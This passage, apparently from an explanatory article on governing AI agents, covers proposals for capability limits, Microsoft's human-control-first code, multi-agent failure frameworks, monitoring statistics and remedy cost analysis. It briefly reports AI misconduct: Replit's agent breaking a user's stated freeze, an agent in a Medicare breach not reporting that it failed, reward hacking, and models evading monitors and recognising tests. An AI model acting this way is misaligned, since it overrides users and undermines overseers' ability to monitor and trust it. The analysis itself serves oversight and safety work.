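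They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Pretraining loss is the same measure on a different scale.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to do things such as write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

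| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also expects that developers could game such a limit and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. That would create more opportunities for reward hacking, so a limit meant to contain capable systems could make them more misaligned. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

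According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability benchmarks that developers run after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one

The two sides disagree less than their dispute over perplexity suggests. Altman and Brockman also want other evaluations, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the models. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is a good reason to worry about monitoring. But Kaplan thinks better independent monitors can track specific kinds of misbehaviour as models grow.

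Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but not against capability limits in general. Enforcement is the harder problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A limit on a model's perplexity also doesn't account for how many copies are running, and roughly 1,200 agents used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

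### Putting human control first

Microsoft's approach is to change what a model prioritizes. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training.

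This rule fits the Medicare breach well, because the agent should have reported that it couldn't get the figure. A learned priority may also help against dangers nobody foresaw, which permissions don't cover. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and Replit's agent broke a freeze that its user had stated repeatedly. Pan and colleagues accept that training on principles can encourage good conduct, but don't think a company should rely on the agent to enforce those principles. They advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were untrusted.

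### The world that agents share

A developer's rules apply only to its own models, which will meet agents that follow other rules or none. Bariach and Harry Law (2026) raise this concern in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back.

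Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately. They argue that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a whole, and that no environment will contain only aligned agents. Law, norms and reputation give even selfish people a reason for restraint, but little of this exists for agents so far. Bariach and Law still consider aligning single models essential, but they propose investing just as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

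The boats illustrate a conflict of interest more than unpredictable behaviour, because anyone who knew the value of the catch could have predicted that some captains would carry on. The familiar remedy is a fine. If a catch is worth £1,000 and one offender in four gets caught, a fine of more than £4,000 makes ignoring the warning unprofitable. But the harbour must be able to identify the boats, and somebody must have the authority to collect the fine.

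Some experimental evidence supports changing the conditions. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues studied, contracts made groups cooperate far more without any change to the models. But a referee enforced every contract. The essay's argument is weakest for agents on the open internet, where its remedy is needed most but nobody can apply it.

### Who is able to act

The Australian framework is organised around this problem. Reid and colleagues sort systems by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in them, which gives three tiers:

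| Who governs the agents | Where the new risks come from | Who can apply the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs them all | Errors that spread between agents, and behaviour that emerges from the group | That organisation |
| Several organisations, under shared rules | Conflicting incentives, and agents whose workings other members can't see | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared rules |
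| No central authority | Agents whose identity nobody can verify, and the collective behaviour of large populations | Each organisation for its own agents, and many organisations acting together |

Each tier also has the risks of the tier before it. If the two bookshops sell through the same online marketplace, the marketplace can cap prices or pause a listing whose price rises too fast. If each sells through its own website, neither shop can make the other change its program, but each can cap its own prices.

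An organisation can change tiers without noticing. Suppose a shop builds a group of customer-service agents to deal with human customers, and then a customer sends an agent to complain on their behalf. The group now includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern.

Reid and colleagues describe the first tier's failures in most practical detail. Some arise between the agents:

- One agent misreads what another has passed on.
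- An error spreads because each agent accepts it as valid input.
- Agents talk one another into a wrong conclusion.
- A group's shared understanding drifts away from the facts, as in the AI Village.
- Information about one user reaches another.

Others are failures of the organisation around the agents. For example, nobody can tell which agent caused the damage or who was responsible for it, a helper agent keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped, or reviewers can't keep up.

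The framework covers single-agent failures only as background and refers readers to other guidance on them, but they still matter. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. Later agents corrected few earlier errors, so a more reliable planner would have helped the whole team.

The framework is useful for identifying who can fix a problem, but not for establishing what caused it. Some failures it classes as group failures also occur with one agent, since a single fast agent can overwhelm its reviewers. A company that used only this framework would learn little about a case like Replit's, which involved one agent. The framework also prescribes no specific controls, so each organisation must weigh their cost against its own risks.

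### What developers measure

Some of the safety figures developers publish describe one model or one decision at a time. Anthropic's recent system cards, which accompany its models, include an automated misalignment score for each model. According to IT之家, the scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower scores are better, though Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests. A score for one model can't show what happens when thirty copies of it share a codebase.

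Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. Across more than a billion decisions, the company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Those blocks might have been scattered over thousands of unrelated tasks, or hundreds of agents might have attempted the same thing within an hour. The rate per decision would be the same, but only the second pattern would suggest a correlated failure.

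Developers also test groups of agents. In August, Anthropic published its experiments on conflict, facts split between agents, and shared coding. OpenAI's list of failures to test for includes carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Outside the companies, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and used multi-agent risk as one of ten categories.

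Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, hidden instructions in data and misaligned goals, but not multi-agent risk. Agreement between the benchmarks about which models were safer was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The sample is too small to rule out some agreement, but a company shouldn't assume that a model that does well on one safety test will do well on another, let alone that it will be safe when it works with other agents.

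Developers can't test every group of agents their customers will build, so some of the testing falls to the customers. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the real system in a sealed environment, starting with a few agents, and adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, to see whether they spread through the group.

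### Choosing a remedy when the cause is uncertain

Suppose a company loses £100,000 a year to failures in a group of agents. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the main cause is too little capability, a 30% chance that the agents are too free to act, and a 20% chance that the cause is interaction. It estimates how much of the loss each remedy would prevent in each case:

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Too little capability | Too free to act | Interaction | Expected saving after cost |
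|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | £20,000 | 80% | 0% | 0% | £20,000 |
| Approval for risky actions | £30,000 | 60% | 80% | 40% | £32,000 |
| Common rules for the agents | £5,000 | 0% | 0% | 90% | £13,000 |

Approval prevents 62% of the loss on average (0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%), so it saves £62,000 and costs £30,000. It is the best single choice because it helps under all three explanations, even though it costs the most and capability is the most likely cause. If the other two causes stay in the same proportion to each other, the better model becomes the best choice only when the company is at least 64% sure that capability is the cause.

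On the same figures, if the company knew the cause, it could choose the best remedy and save £60,000, £50,000 or £85,000, depending on the cause, for an average of £62,000. That is £30,000 more than it can expect to save from approval alone, so an intervention test that costs a few thousand pounds could easily pay for itself. Real causes overlap, so a company should also work out the cost of combining remedies. Two remedies that catch the same errors save less together than the sum of their separate savings.

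Some simple remedies help under more than one explanation. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request that doesn't mention the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see two blank fields and ask for the missing details. The form helps both when an agent seldom asks questions and when a handoff loses information, so the company doesn't have to decide which caused the mistake. Replacing an agent with a fixed sequence of steps, where the task allows it, also reduces both autonomy and interaction.

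Averages are a poor guide when nobody can undo the harm. If a failure takes an hour to fix, the company can try the cheapest remedy, count the failures and try another, but it can't risk this when one failure could destroy its only copy of a database. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for serious or irreversible ones. If a group of agents takes 2,000 actions a day and 60 are irreversible, a reviewer who can check 100 a day properly has time for all 60, but would have to skim if every action needed approval. The company can test whether the reviewer is still paying attention by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

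Backups and rollback limit the damage whatever the cause, as long as the agents can't delete the backups. Where rollback is impossible, the company should restrict the agents first, then look for the cause by running the intervention tests in a sealed copy of the system. If a better model removes the failures there, the company can buy it, but should keep the reviewer until the errors caught in real use are rare too.
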